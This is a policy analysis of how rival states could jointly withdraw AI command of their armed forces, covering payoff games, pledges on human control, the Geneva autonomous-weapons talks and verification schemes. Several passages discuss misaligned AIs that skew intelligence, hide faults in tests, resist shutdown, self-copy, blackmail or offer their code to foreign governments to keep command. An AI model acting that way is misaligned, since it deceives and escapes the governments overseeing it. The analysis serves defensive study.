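
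### Adding the AI's danger to the game

The two-state game can show how serious the danger must be before it changes a government's choice. Let L be the loss a government expects from its own AI, which is the probability that the AI does serious harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The government subtracts L from its payoff whenever it keeps the AI. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

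| | Rival revokes | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **State revokes** | 4 | 0 |
| **State keeps** | 3 − L or 5 − L | 2 − L |

In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose being the only state with AI command is worth 5 before subtracting L, the loss from keeping it. If the rival revokes AI command, the state gets 4 by revoking and 5 − L by keeping, so revoking is better once L is above 1. If the rival keeps it, the state gets 0 by revoking and 2 − L by keeping, so revoking is better only once L is above 2. When L is between 1 and 2, the state does best by matching its rival, which makes this an assurance game. When L is above 2, the state does better by revoking whatever the rival does.

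With *p* again as the probability that the rival revokes, the results for some values of L are these:

| Expected loss L | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Keep, whatever the rival does | Revoke if *p* is above 2/3 |
| **0.5** | Keep, whatever the rival does | Revoke if *p* is above 1/2 |
| **1.5** | Revoke if *p* is above 1/2 | Revoke if *p* is above 1/6 |
| **2.5** | Revoke, whatever the rival does | Revoke, whatever the rival does |

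Doubts about their own AI can therefore help two rival governments cooperate, but only if both have them. A rival that has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and trusts its AI will keep it in command.

Each AI may also harm the other state, for instance by starting a war that neither government wants. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each AI does 0.8 of damage to its owner and another 0.8 to the other state. If the rival keeps its AI, a state suffers the damage from it whether or not it gives up its own, so only its own L of 0.8 affects its choice. That is too small to make it revoke. Both states therefore keep their AIs, and each ends with 2 − 0.8 − 0.8, or 0.4, when both could have had 4 by revoking together. Each government undercounts the damage from its AI because half of it falls on the other state. A government that counted the full 1.6 would prefer to revoke together with the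 rival.

Some of the danger may arise only when two AIs face each other. Scharre compares automated forces with high-speed trading programs, which have contributed to sudden market crashes, and fears a "flash war" that escalates faster than people can react. Nobody can halt two armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading. A government that unilaterally revoked AI command would remove this part of the danger, so it should add this part to L if it expects its rival to keep AI command.

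### A secure deterrent

A state can also risk revoking AI command if it would be reasonably safe without it. Suppose the state has nuclear weapons that could survive any first strike, so that revoking alone has a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0. In the assurance game with L at zero, the average payoff from revoking is then 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), or 1.5 + 2.5*p*, while the average payoff from keeping AI command is still 2 + *p*. The probability of the rival revoking that the state needs in order to revoke falls from 2/3 to 1/3. If L is also above 0.5, the state should revoke whatever the rival does.

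A secure deterrent helps less in the prisoner's dilemma. It protects a state that has revoked AI command, but if the rival revokes, the state's payoff is 5 − L for keeping AI command and 4 for revoking it. If L is below 1, a state with a secure deterrent would still prefer to be the only one with AI command.

Horowitz gives some support to the idea that a secure deterrent encourages caution. He expects that the more confident nuclear-armed states are that they can retaliate after a first strike, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed, though he acknowledges that the evidence is still thin. He is writing about AI in nuclear systems, so applying his view to AI command of drones or aircraft is an extension. A nuclear threat is less believable as an answer to a small conventional attack, so a state that mainly feared such attacks would get less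 than 1.5 by revoking alone.

AI might also weaken the deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defense. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

A technological lead might similarly let a government revoke AI command at acceptable risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would allow the United States to give up part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States had such a lead, and that the United States might not use the lead for safety. A government that considered every lead too small to risk would never feel free to revoke AI command.

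### When the AI advises on its own future

The calculations so far assume that a government can estimate L and *p* for itself. After a war in which an AI commanded the forces, the same AI might also collect and summarize intelligence on the rival.

A misaligned AI could keep its command by understating the probability that the rival will revoke, without having to invent an attack. Suppose the true probability is 70 percent, which is enough for the government to revoke in the assurance game with L at zero. If the AI reported 60 percent, the government would leave it in command, and nobody could easily prove that the estimate was dishonest. Scharre warns that even an AI without this aim might feed analysts selected information that confirmed their existing beliefs about an enemy.

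Glaser's rule applies to the AI's reports as well as to the rival's actions. If the AI would describe the rival as dangerous whether or not the rival was, the government should give that description no weight as evidence. The government would then need sources that the AI did not handle, such as diplomats, defectors and human analysts with access to the original material. If it had let those sources decline during the war, it would have to rely on the AI to assess the rival while also trying to assess the AI.

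A misaligned AI might also lower the government's estimate of L by hiding its faults. If it has a 10 percent chance of doing harm worth 25, L is 2.5, and the government should revoke the AI's command whatever the rival does. But if good behavior in tests persuades officials that the chance is only 2 percent, they will put L at 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, they will then keep the AI in command whatever the rival does.

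This concern has some basis in current systems. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behavior. In the CNAS essay, Scharre lists test cases in which AI systems lied, tried to blackmail users, deliberately underperformed and attempted to copy themselves to avoid deletion. He calls such scheming "a new kind of insider threat" for armed forces. These cases are evidence that AI can deceive and that researchers can sometimes detect it, but they do not show how often deception goes undetected.

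An attempt to revoke an AI's command could provoke the AI. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible security dilemma between people and a very capable AI, in which people fear the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Both may then have an incentive to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. They also cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligent AI could send copies of its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Bush could announce on television that he was retiring nuclear artillery shells because the shells could not react to the announcement. A government that distrusted its AI, however, might have to prepare in secret, so it could not invite its rival to revoke at the same time.

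The rival's AI may be no more trustworthy than a government's own. The rival government might sincerely promise to revoke its AI's command and then fail to do so, or its AI might persuade it that the other side was cheating. Two misaligned AIs could keep a rivalry going without communicating if each gave its own government an exaggerated account of the threat. Officials who considered this possibility would trust the rival's promises less, but they would also have a reason to talk to their counterparts directly, since both governments might be receiving the same kind of false warning.

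Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share research on AI safety even if they cannot agree on limits. No state wants its rival to lose control of an AI, and during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The recommendation is sensible, but in the game it can make governments less willing to revoke. If better safety methods lower L from 1.5 to 0.5, a government in the prisoner's dilemma no longer wants to revoke even if its rival does. Both sides keep their AIs and get 1.5 each, which is more than the 0.5 they would get by keeping more dangerous AIs but much less than the 4 they would get if both revoked. Methods for detecting misalignment have less of this drawback, because they would raise the estimate of L for an AI that really was dangerous.

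### Leaders who guard their authority

Some doubt that governments will give AI enough authority for revoking it to become a problem. In a King's College London study, language models in simulated international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. AI Frontiers accepts the result but argues that no leader would give an AI that role. Politicians usually trust their own judgment, and a democratic leader who proposed to let a machine decide on nuclear war would soon lose office. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share such decisions. In China, only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions, though a government would be unlikely to publicize its most secret projects.

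The argument is convincing for nuclear launch, which AI Frontiers mainly addresses, but weaker for conventional war. An AI that commands drones or air defenses takes decisions away from junior officers, which a national leader may not mind. A leader who distrusts his generals might even prefer an AI he expects to obey him.

AI command could also grow without anyone choosing it. Scharre compares this to how cars acquired automatic braking, lane keeping and parking one feature at a time. He reports a strong belief among American officers that humans should stay "in the loop", although this is not official policy. He expects battlefield success to ultimately decide whether they do. If leaders guard their authority, they will probably be more willing to revoke AI command after a war, provided they know how much authority they have lost.

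### A contest of adoption

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre also disputes the idea of an AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires rivals' military spending to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year. One estimate put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget.

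That figure is now old. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The two estimates must count different things, since the older figure for one country in 2020 is higher than the newer figure for the whole world in 2022. Even the 2028 forecast is a small part of world military spending, so AI spending alone would not meet Wallace's definition.

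Scharre instead describes a security dilemma in which states compete to adopt a general-purpose technology, and each state's faster reactions make the others less safe. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) also describes a competition over adoption. China uses state-directed projects and procurement to turn civilian AI into military capability, while the Pentagon hopes that a few demonstration projects will force the rest of a divided organization to follow.

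Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, and suggest that American companies and officials have promoted much of the talk of a race. China could still be adopting AI quickly for its armed forces. But if Americans are exaggerating Chinese ambitions, as they once exaggerated the readiness of Soviet divisions, they may also underestimate the chance that China would revoke AI command.

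Revoking AI command is no easier if the rivalry is not called an "arms race." A government can end a naval race by canceling the next ships, but adopting AI changes how officers train, plan and give orders. The national security bodies the United States created in 1947 outlasted the Soviet Union because presidents and commanders had come to depend on them. An AI that officers used every day might remain in place for the same reason, even after the rival had given up its own.

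## What states have pledged about human control of military AI

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Two years later, an American official described a broader but vaguer understanding between the United States and China about military operations in general. Neither is a treaty, but both came before any state had publicly given AI general command of its forces.

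### Nuclear weapons

All five nuclear powers recognized by the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) have said that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording and lists no statement from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Occasion | Commitment |
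|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Report to the NPT Review Conference, May 2026 | To keep a human "in the loop" in all cases "for informing and executing the President's decisions" on nuclear use |
| **Russia** | Report to the same conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) |
| **China** | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
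| **Britain** | Defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| **France** | Working paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| **India** | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
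| **Pakistan** | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear use and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

These statements differ in how much of the process humans must control. Biden and Xi's statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI could still analyze the warning data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a president gave the order. The American, British and French paper of 2022 is stronger because it also covers the steps that inform a decision. A misaligned AI could do great harm at that stage even without the authority to launch weapons.

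Russia accepts human control in general but resists attempts to define it. In December 2024 it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", but it opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it. Russia is right that the phrase is vague, but its own promise that human judgment will play a "decisive role" is also vague. China went beyond nuclear weapons in a white paper of November 2025, which called for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, though the word "relevant" lets China decide which systems this covers.

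The American commitment has outlasted one change of government. Biden's administration adopted it in October 2022, and the Trump administration repeated it in May 2026. Congress also wrote a version into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. Jervis doubted that governments could bind their successors, but this promise is easy for later presidents to keep, since few would want to give up the decision to use nuclear weapons.

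### In the loop and on the loop

The U.S. Defense Department's 2012 definition says a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorize attacks on them. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated attack, but the system can choose and strike targets without that person's input. For example, a warship's crew is on the loop when the ship's air defenses are in automatic mode.

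The two arrangements differ most when the human does nothing. A weapon with a human in the loop waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. If an enemy jams a drone's radio link, a drone that needs approval has to hold its fire, while one that doesn't can keep attacking. Armed forces that expect jamming therefore have a reason to prefer having a human on the loop.

The 2012 definition comes from the United States, and states have not agreed on a common one. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers about how to put human control into practice or enforce it.

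### From the September dialogue to Shenzhen

Two months later, after a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which could host such discussions and was to meet by November. It also announced a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, which in these documents means AI in general.

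Officials could use the channel to check an AI's warnings about the other country. But Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. A government might not want to report that its AI had attacked the wrong target, even though its rival would most need to hear about such a failure.

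Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the U.S. Treasury secretary, described their agreement on military AI to the television channel CNBC. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". "Any military decisions" would cover a single drone strike, but the last statement might cover only the decision to start a campaign.

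China's official account is more cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's proposal, reports no reply from Trump on the subject, and does not mention military use. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relations.

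Bessent may have described a general remark as an agreement, or China may have preferred not to publicize a military commitment. Some understanding is plausible, since Beijing had already called for human control of weapons in its 2025 white paper. But if the two governments later disagreed about what they had promised, neither could point to a text that both had published. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

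### Approval in six seconds

Such wording may require very little. Suppose an AI directs a country's drones during a war and proposes 600 strikes an hour, and a single officer must approve them all. The officer has six seconds per strike, which is too short to check where the coordinates came from or whether the building is still in military use, and so approves nearly everything. The government can truthfully say that a human took part in every decision, even though the AI has in effect chosen the targets.

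The government could solve this problem by assigning more people. Reviewing each strike for five minutes would take 50 officers working at once and delay every attack by five minutes. A state that pledged a minimum review time would therefore have to accept more staff and slower attacks, but it could pledge that a human will be "involved" while changing almost nothing.

The 2012 American definition is somewhat stricter because it requires the operator to select the targets as well as authorize the attacks. An officer who only confirms an AI's choices has arguably not selected anything. Bessent's last version is much looser. A president could order a campaign and then leave an AI to run it for six months, and this version would be satisfied because a human was involved in launching the operation. The AI would still have AI command in the full sense.

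### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

While Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were discussing binding rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which 128 states have ratified, has separate protocols for particular kinds of weapons. Its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes these as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The experts who prepared the conference agreed on this description only provisionally.

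Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). These states argued that the drafters of the existing laws of war had not considered automated targeting.

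As the conference opened on 16 November, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that both countries looked set to resist. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons.

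The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how this affected the final night. He writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so he is not neutral, but his account of the changing drafts is detailed. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

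Under the final decision of 21 November, government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument. Only afterward will states choose whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and any member can block the result. In the meantime, states may continue to develop, buy and use autonomous weapons. The general laws of war still apply to these weapons, so NPR overstates the case when it concludes that they will remain "unregulated" for at least two years.

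Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but allowed that others might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a "clear and immediate" mandate for negotiations. There was some progress, since the experts will now draft the instrument itself. Their previous task, as quoted by the UN disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". But the states that opposed binding rules in 2026 will still be able to block them in 2028.

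Løvold thinks states that want a treaty should now pursue it outside the CCW. They could move faster without Russia and the United States, and their treaty might set a standard that others later adopted. But it would do little for a mutual rollback, because it would not bind the rivals who would have to carry one out.

Even a strong CCW protocol might not cover AI command if it regulated only weapons and not who may order their use. If an AI ordered human pilots to bomb a bridge, their aircraft would probably not count as autonomous weapons because humans would be flying them, even though no human had decided on the attack.

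### How much the pledges are worth

Governments can more easily promise not to delegate command to AI than take command back later, because the officers and staffs who direct today's forces are still in place and no government would have to give up an advantage it had already gained. If two rival states both delegated command during a later war, their earlier pledges could help when the war ended. Each leader could present taking command back from AI as keeping the country's promise, which may be easier to defend at home than a concession to a rival. Officials who oppose AI command could also cite the pledge in debates within their own government.

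The pledges are weak evidence of what a state will do. They set no common definitions, checks or penalties, so a government that planned to hand its forces to an AI could make the same pledges as readily as one that did not. By Glaser's rule, they should therefore not change anyone's estimate of what a government will do. The nuclear pledges mostly rule out what leaders do not want to do. The Shenzhen understanding concerns conventional war, where leaders are more tempted to delegate to AI, but nothing Bessent described would clearly require the Pentagon to change its plans for AI agents that manage battles.

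American conduct in Geneva that week adds to the doubt but does not settle it. A government would resist binding rules if it wanted to keep AI command as an option, but also if it expected to obey them and thought its rivals would cheat.

A pledge could still affect a close decision if it were somewhat harder for an insincere government to make. Suppose a state sees a 60 percent chance that its rival would revoke AI command, but needs a two-thirds chance for revoking to be worthwhile, as in the earlier assurance game. If every rival would make the pledge, hearing it leaves the estimate at 60 percent. But if 90 percent of rivals that would revoke make the pledge, and only 60 percent of those that would not, hearing it should raise the estimate to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.24), or about 69 percent, which is enough to make revoking worthwhile.

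A vague pledge is easy to accept, so accepting it reveals little about a government's intentions. A government that intended to keep AI command would be more hesitant to promise five minutes of human review for each strike. If nobody could check, it might still sign and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. But the unverified nuclear pledges that the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1991 led to large withdrawals of weapons, because both governments wanted to withdraw them.

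Even before they work out how to verify the Shenzhen understanding, Washington and Beijing could make it more informative by publishing the same text and saying which operations count as "major" and what a human must do to be "involved". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

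## How two states could withdraw AI command together

Even with a clearly worded pledge, Washington and Beijing would have nothing to count to check compliance. Command authority is a rule about who decides, and a government can change or restore it with an order to its officers and a new software setting. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that the same AI model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory".

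Arms inspectors have usually had something to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under the treaty on intermediate-range forces told the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI. Researchers can partly trace how a model produces its output, but not well enough to convince every expert.

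### Breakout time measured in hours

A short breakout time makes it safer to revoke AI command first, but it also makes cheating easier. If restoring AI command takes six hours, a rival can revoke it, pass every inspection and restore it the night before an attack. Inspections give useful warning only if they can detect cheating in less time than breakout takes. Monthly visits would be enough to monitor a shipyard but almost useless against software that a technician can reload overnight.

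Aarne and Petrie (2025), writing about races to develop AI in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see an advantage in agreements that are easy to leave. A state gains less from cheating if its rival can respond at once. When the rules are built into hardware, a state that secretly finds a way around them could gain a long lead while its rival is still bound. The drawback of easy exit is that the whole agreement could collapse in a day. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a violator could do anything decisive within hours, but this is less reassuring for AI command, because a surprise attack by thousands of drones might do most of its damage in the first few hours.

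A government could lengthen its breakout time, the time it would need to restore AI command, by changing the equipment that carries the AI's orders to the weapons. Deleting the AI wouldn't be convincing, because the government couldn't prove that it kept no copy. Suppose a state has 20,000 drones, each with a control unit that accepts only orders signed by an officer, and that replacing a unit takes ten minutes. A hundred technicians would need about 33 hours to return the whole force to AI command, and satellites or informers would be more likely to notice this work than a software update. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the naval powers similarly disabled their surplus ships before scrapping them.

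### Which powers to withdraw

An agreement could cover three powers, which differ in how much a rival could see.

| Power | Who would take it over | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordering strikes** | Officers with time to review each strike | The number of officers, and how fast orders go out in an exercise |
| **Choosing targets** | Intelligence analysts and targeting staffs | Whether those staffs exist, but not whose suggestions they follow |
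| **Planning campaigns** | Senior commanders and their staffs | Almost nothing, since an officer can consult an AI in private |

The power to order strikes is the best one to withdraw first. It is the easiest of the three to observe, and a misaligned AI could do the most immediate harm with it. Withdrawing only this power would leave officers approving target lists that the AI had drawn up, so target selection should follow soon after. Planning may not be worth including in a treaty, because neither side could detect a violation. A government that distrusted its AI should still stop using it for planning, for its own safety.

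The two states would probably leave missile defenses automatic. They would have to define this exemption narrowly, by type of interceptor and by location, or a state could keep an AI that commanded attack drones and call it air defense.

Under one possible schedule, both AIs would lose the authority to order attacks on an agreed day, with observers from each side in some of the other's command posts. Over the next year, the two armies would rebuild their targeting staffs one region at a time, and neither would start on a new region until the other had finished the previous one. Both would then hold an exercise at wartime pace without AI command. If the exercises went well, both sides would remove the equipment that connects their AIs to their weapons. Neither side would keep its most valuable power until the end, whereas the United States would have kept its bombs until the end under the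 Baruch Plan.

The states would also need a right to resume AI command, since a government under attack would ignore an absolute ban. They could let a state resume immediately after an armed attack and require notice, perhaps 30 days, in all other cases. A determined cheater could still resume early, but doing so would be a clear breach. A government that suspected its old AI of misalignment would want the right to field a tested replacement instead of restoring the old system.

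Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, has a more radical way to handle a breakdown. It was proposed by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could destroy computing capacity that the other had added since the deal, either with kill switches or because the new data centers stood in third countries. This might work for research computers, but an army would be much less willing to fight with equipment that its enemy could switch off.

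### Simultaneous, alternating and unilateral steps

If both states revoke their AI systems' command authority at the same moment, neither has to go first. Acting together is easier with software than with ships, because two governments can change the permissions within the same hour. But both must be ready on the same day, and the state with fewer officers trained to take over will want to wait.

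Alternating steps allow the two states to move at different speeds. In the earlier illustration, both states start with 2, each gets 4 if both revoke, and a state that revokes alone gets 0. Suppose they divide the change into ten equal parts. The state that goes first on one part risks 0.2 to gain 0.2. It still needs a better than even chance that the rival will follow, but if it guesses wrong, it loses 0.2 instead of 2.

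The state also learns from each of its rival's responses. Suppose it starts with a 50 percent estimate that the rival is sincere, and expects a sincere rival to match every step and an insincere one to match each step only half the time. After three matched steps, its estimate rises to 89 percent. A patient cheater could defeat this test by matching every step that requires little sacrifice and stopping before the first that requires a large one, so even the early steps must involve some real sacrifice.

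An announced unilateral step works well when a state would be glad to give up the power anyway, as with Nixon's germ weapons and George H. W. Bush's nuclear artillery. A government could start by taking back from AI the decisions about whether to widen a war, though its rival would learn little from this because the government would give up so little.

Revoking an AI's command would be more persuasive if the government could also prove its reason for doing so. Aarne and Petrie suggest that trustworthy records of a data center's work could prove to foreigners that a model had, for example, tried to cheat on its safety tests. Without proof, the rival might take a warning about the model as a trick to make it overcautious. If the rival believed the warning, it might worry more about its own AI and be more inclined to revoke that AI's command too.

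### Observers and decision logs

Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, NATO and Warsaw Pact states invited each other to observe large military exercises in Europe. Observers could check an exercise held without AI command by comparing the number of strike orders with the number of officers. If each strike takes five minutes to review, ten officers can approve at most 120 an hour, so a much faster pace would show that they were not reviewing the orders properly. Observers could also ask the hosts to cut a drone's radio link to see whether the drone held its fire.

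These tests would show that an army can fight without AI command, which is useful because an army that can't is unlikely to give up AI command for long. They would not show how the army would fight in a real war, or what was happening at command posts the observers never saw.

Decision logs could cover the time between visits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that AI chips could keep a tamper-evident log of their activity, and command posts could apply the same idea to orders. Each entry would record an order, the time, the officer's electronic signature and a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous entry. The state would send its rival the latest fingerprint every day. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the orders, but the state could not later change an old entry without changing every fingerprint after it. Inspectors could pick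 entries at random, perhaps after a year's delay, and check how long each officer had taken.

A log might not reveal that an AI had used an officer's signature, and it would omit orders sent by another route. Inspectors could look for missing orders by comparing the log with launches their own satellites and radars had detected. In peacetime there would be few launches to compare, mostly from exercises.

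### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give one of the most detailed accounts of how states could check compliance with rules on AI. They consider only large-scale work, which uses thousands of advanced chips for months. They divide verification into four tasks: checking that a state has declared its computing truthfully, that the declared computing obeys the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that no large hidden data centers exist. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest.

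They propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle do all four tasks. Their study does not cover command systems, so the last column is an inference.

| Layer | How it works | Reach into AI command |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | The chip runs only approved system software and keeps signed traces of its work. | Could cover small systems, if armies put such chips in weapons and command posts. |
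| **Network taps** | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. | Could cover declared command centers, but not an AI running on a single chip. |
| **Analog sensors** | Meters record power use and similar signals, which should match the declared work. | Poor, since a small system could hide within the margin of error. |
| **Whistleblower programs** | Staff report violations through a protected channel. | Uncertain, because soldiers who talk to a foreign inspector may face prison. |
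| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies. | Useful at declared command posts. |
| **National intelligence** | Each state uses its own spies, intercepts and hacking. | The only layer likely to reach secret sites, but hard to prove to others. |

The layers based on people need little new technology and could begin soon. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. They also doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would expose small uses of AI, since few people need to know about them. AI command might be an exception because many people handle an army's orders, but if the AI issued those orders in a general's name, only a few people at headquarters would know their source. It could take years for one of them to talk, as it did with the Soviet germ program.

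Other proposals have similar limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) realistically assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on cheating, but it concentrates on general-purpose AI and leaves autonomous weapons to other agreements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms, including some for finding covert projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes that the security features of today's chips are too weak for remote control. States would therefore have to gather their chips at declared sites or destroy them, and an army could not gather the chips in its drones without grounding the drones.

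### Small systems in secret places

Training an advanced model takes an enormous data center, but running a finished one takes much less hardware. Baker and colleagues add that small AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. A command system might therefore fit in a bunker or on a ship.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. It estimates that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. A site with the power of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would be difficult to hide, but the paper cannot fully rule one out. A command system that used 1,000 chips would need only a thousandth of the untraced million.

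Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, are more optimistic about research computing. They report that about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new center. A secret project with the remaining 1 percent could not keep up with open ones. This is a good argument about who will build the most advanced AI, but it does not help much with AI command, because a cheater would already have a working system and would only need to run it.

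Monitoring large sites could still help indirectly, by showing that civilian data centers were not directing the army and by limiting the training of new military models. The cheater's hidden AI would then gradually become outdated and less worth keeping. But this would take years, and it would do nothing about the AI that had just fought the war.

### Guarantees built into hardware

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose equipment that could in principle check the AI inside a weapon. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes. The processor can then sign a limited statement, such as that a model used less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing the details. If anyone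 tries to open the case, the processor erases the secret key that makes its signatures valid, and it could also destroy the AI chip.

The processor could just report on the AI chip, or it could also enforce rules. For example, it might block a model from running unless certain states had approved it. It could also stop the chip if the owner did not install an approved update every few months, which would keep old rules from lasting forever.

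Rivals would have to trust the device, so Aarne and Petrie recommend an open design that experts from all sides could examine. If that failed, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would shut down whenever the two disagreed. Inspectors would also test finished devices, perhaps one in every thousand. At that rate, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one tampered device if a manufacturer had altered 1,000, but only about a 10 percent chance if it had altered 100. Sampling is therefore least likely to catch tampering when a state needs few chips.

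Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might use such devices to prove that their drones require a human in the loop, but they call the idea speculative. Someone would first have to turn "human in the loop" into a rule that a chip could check. The device could confirm that an approval code had arrived, but could not easily detect whether an officer had thought about the strike. A state could also replace the sealed chip with an ordinary one when war began. Petrie and colleagues call this "a very difficult problem". Even a partial solution that slowed replacement would help, because it would add to breakout time.

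The same hardware might help a government control its own forces. Aarne and Petrie note that whoever controls the AI systems of a largely AI-based military will in effect control the country. A device that rejected orders without an officer's signature would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to keep command after it was revoked. A government could therefore want such devices even if its rival never inspected them.

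### How likely cheaters must be to get caught

Verification can deter cheating without being perfect. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 if both sides revoke AI command and 5 if it secretly keeps its AI in command while the rival revokes. Suppose that if inspectors catch it, the rival restores its own AI and each side gets 2. If *d* is the probability of detection, a cheating state gets 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* on average, or 5 − 3*d*. When *d* is above 1/3, this is less than the 4 it would get if both sides revoked.

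The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how much a state could gain by it. If a secret AI command could win a war outright, undetected cheating might be worth 10. The expected value of cheating would then be 10 − 8*d*, and the chance of detection, *d*, would have to exceed 3/4. A state that fears its own AI needs less monitoring. If the AI's expected harm to its owner is 0.5, as in the earlier game, the original threshold of 1/3 falls to 1/6, but the threshold of 3/4 falls only to about 0.69.

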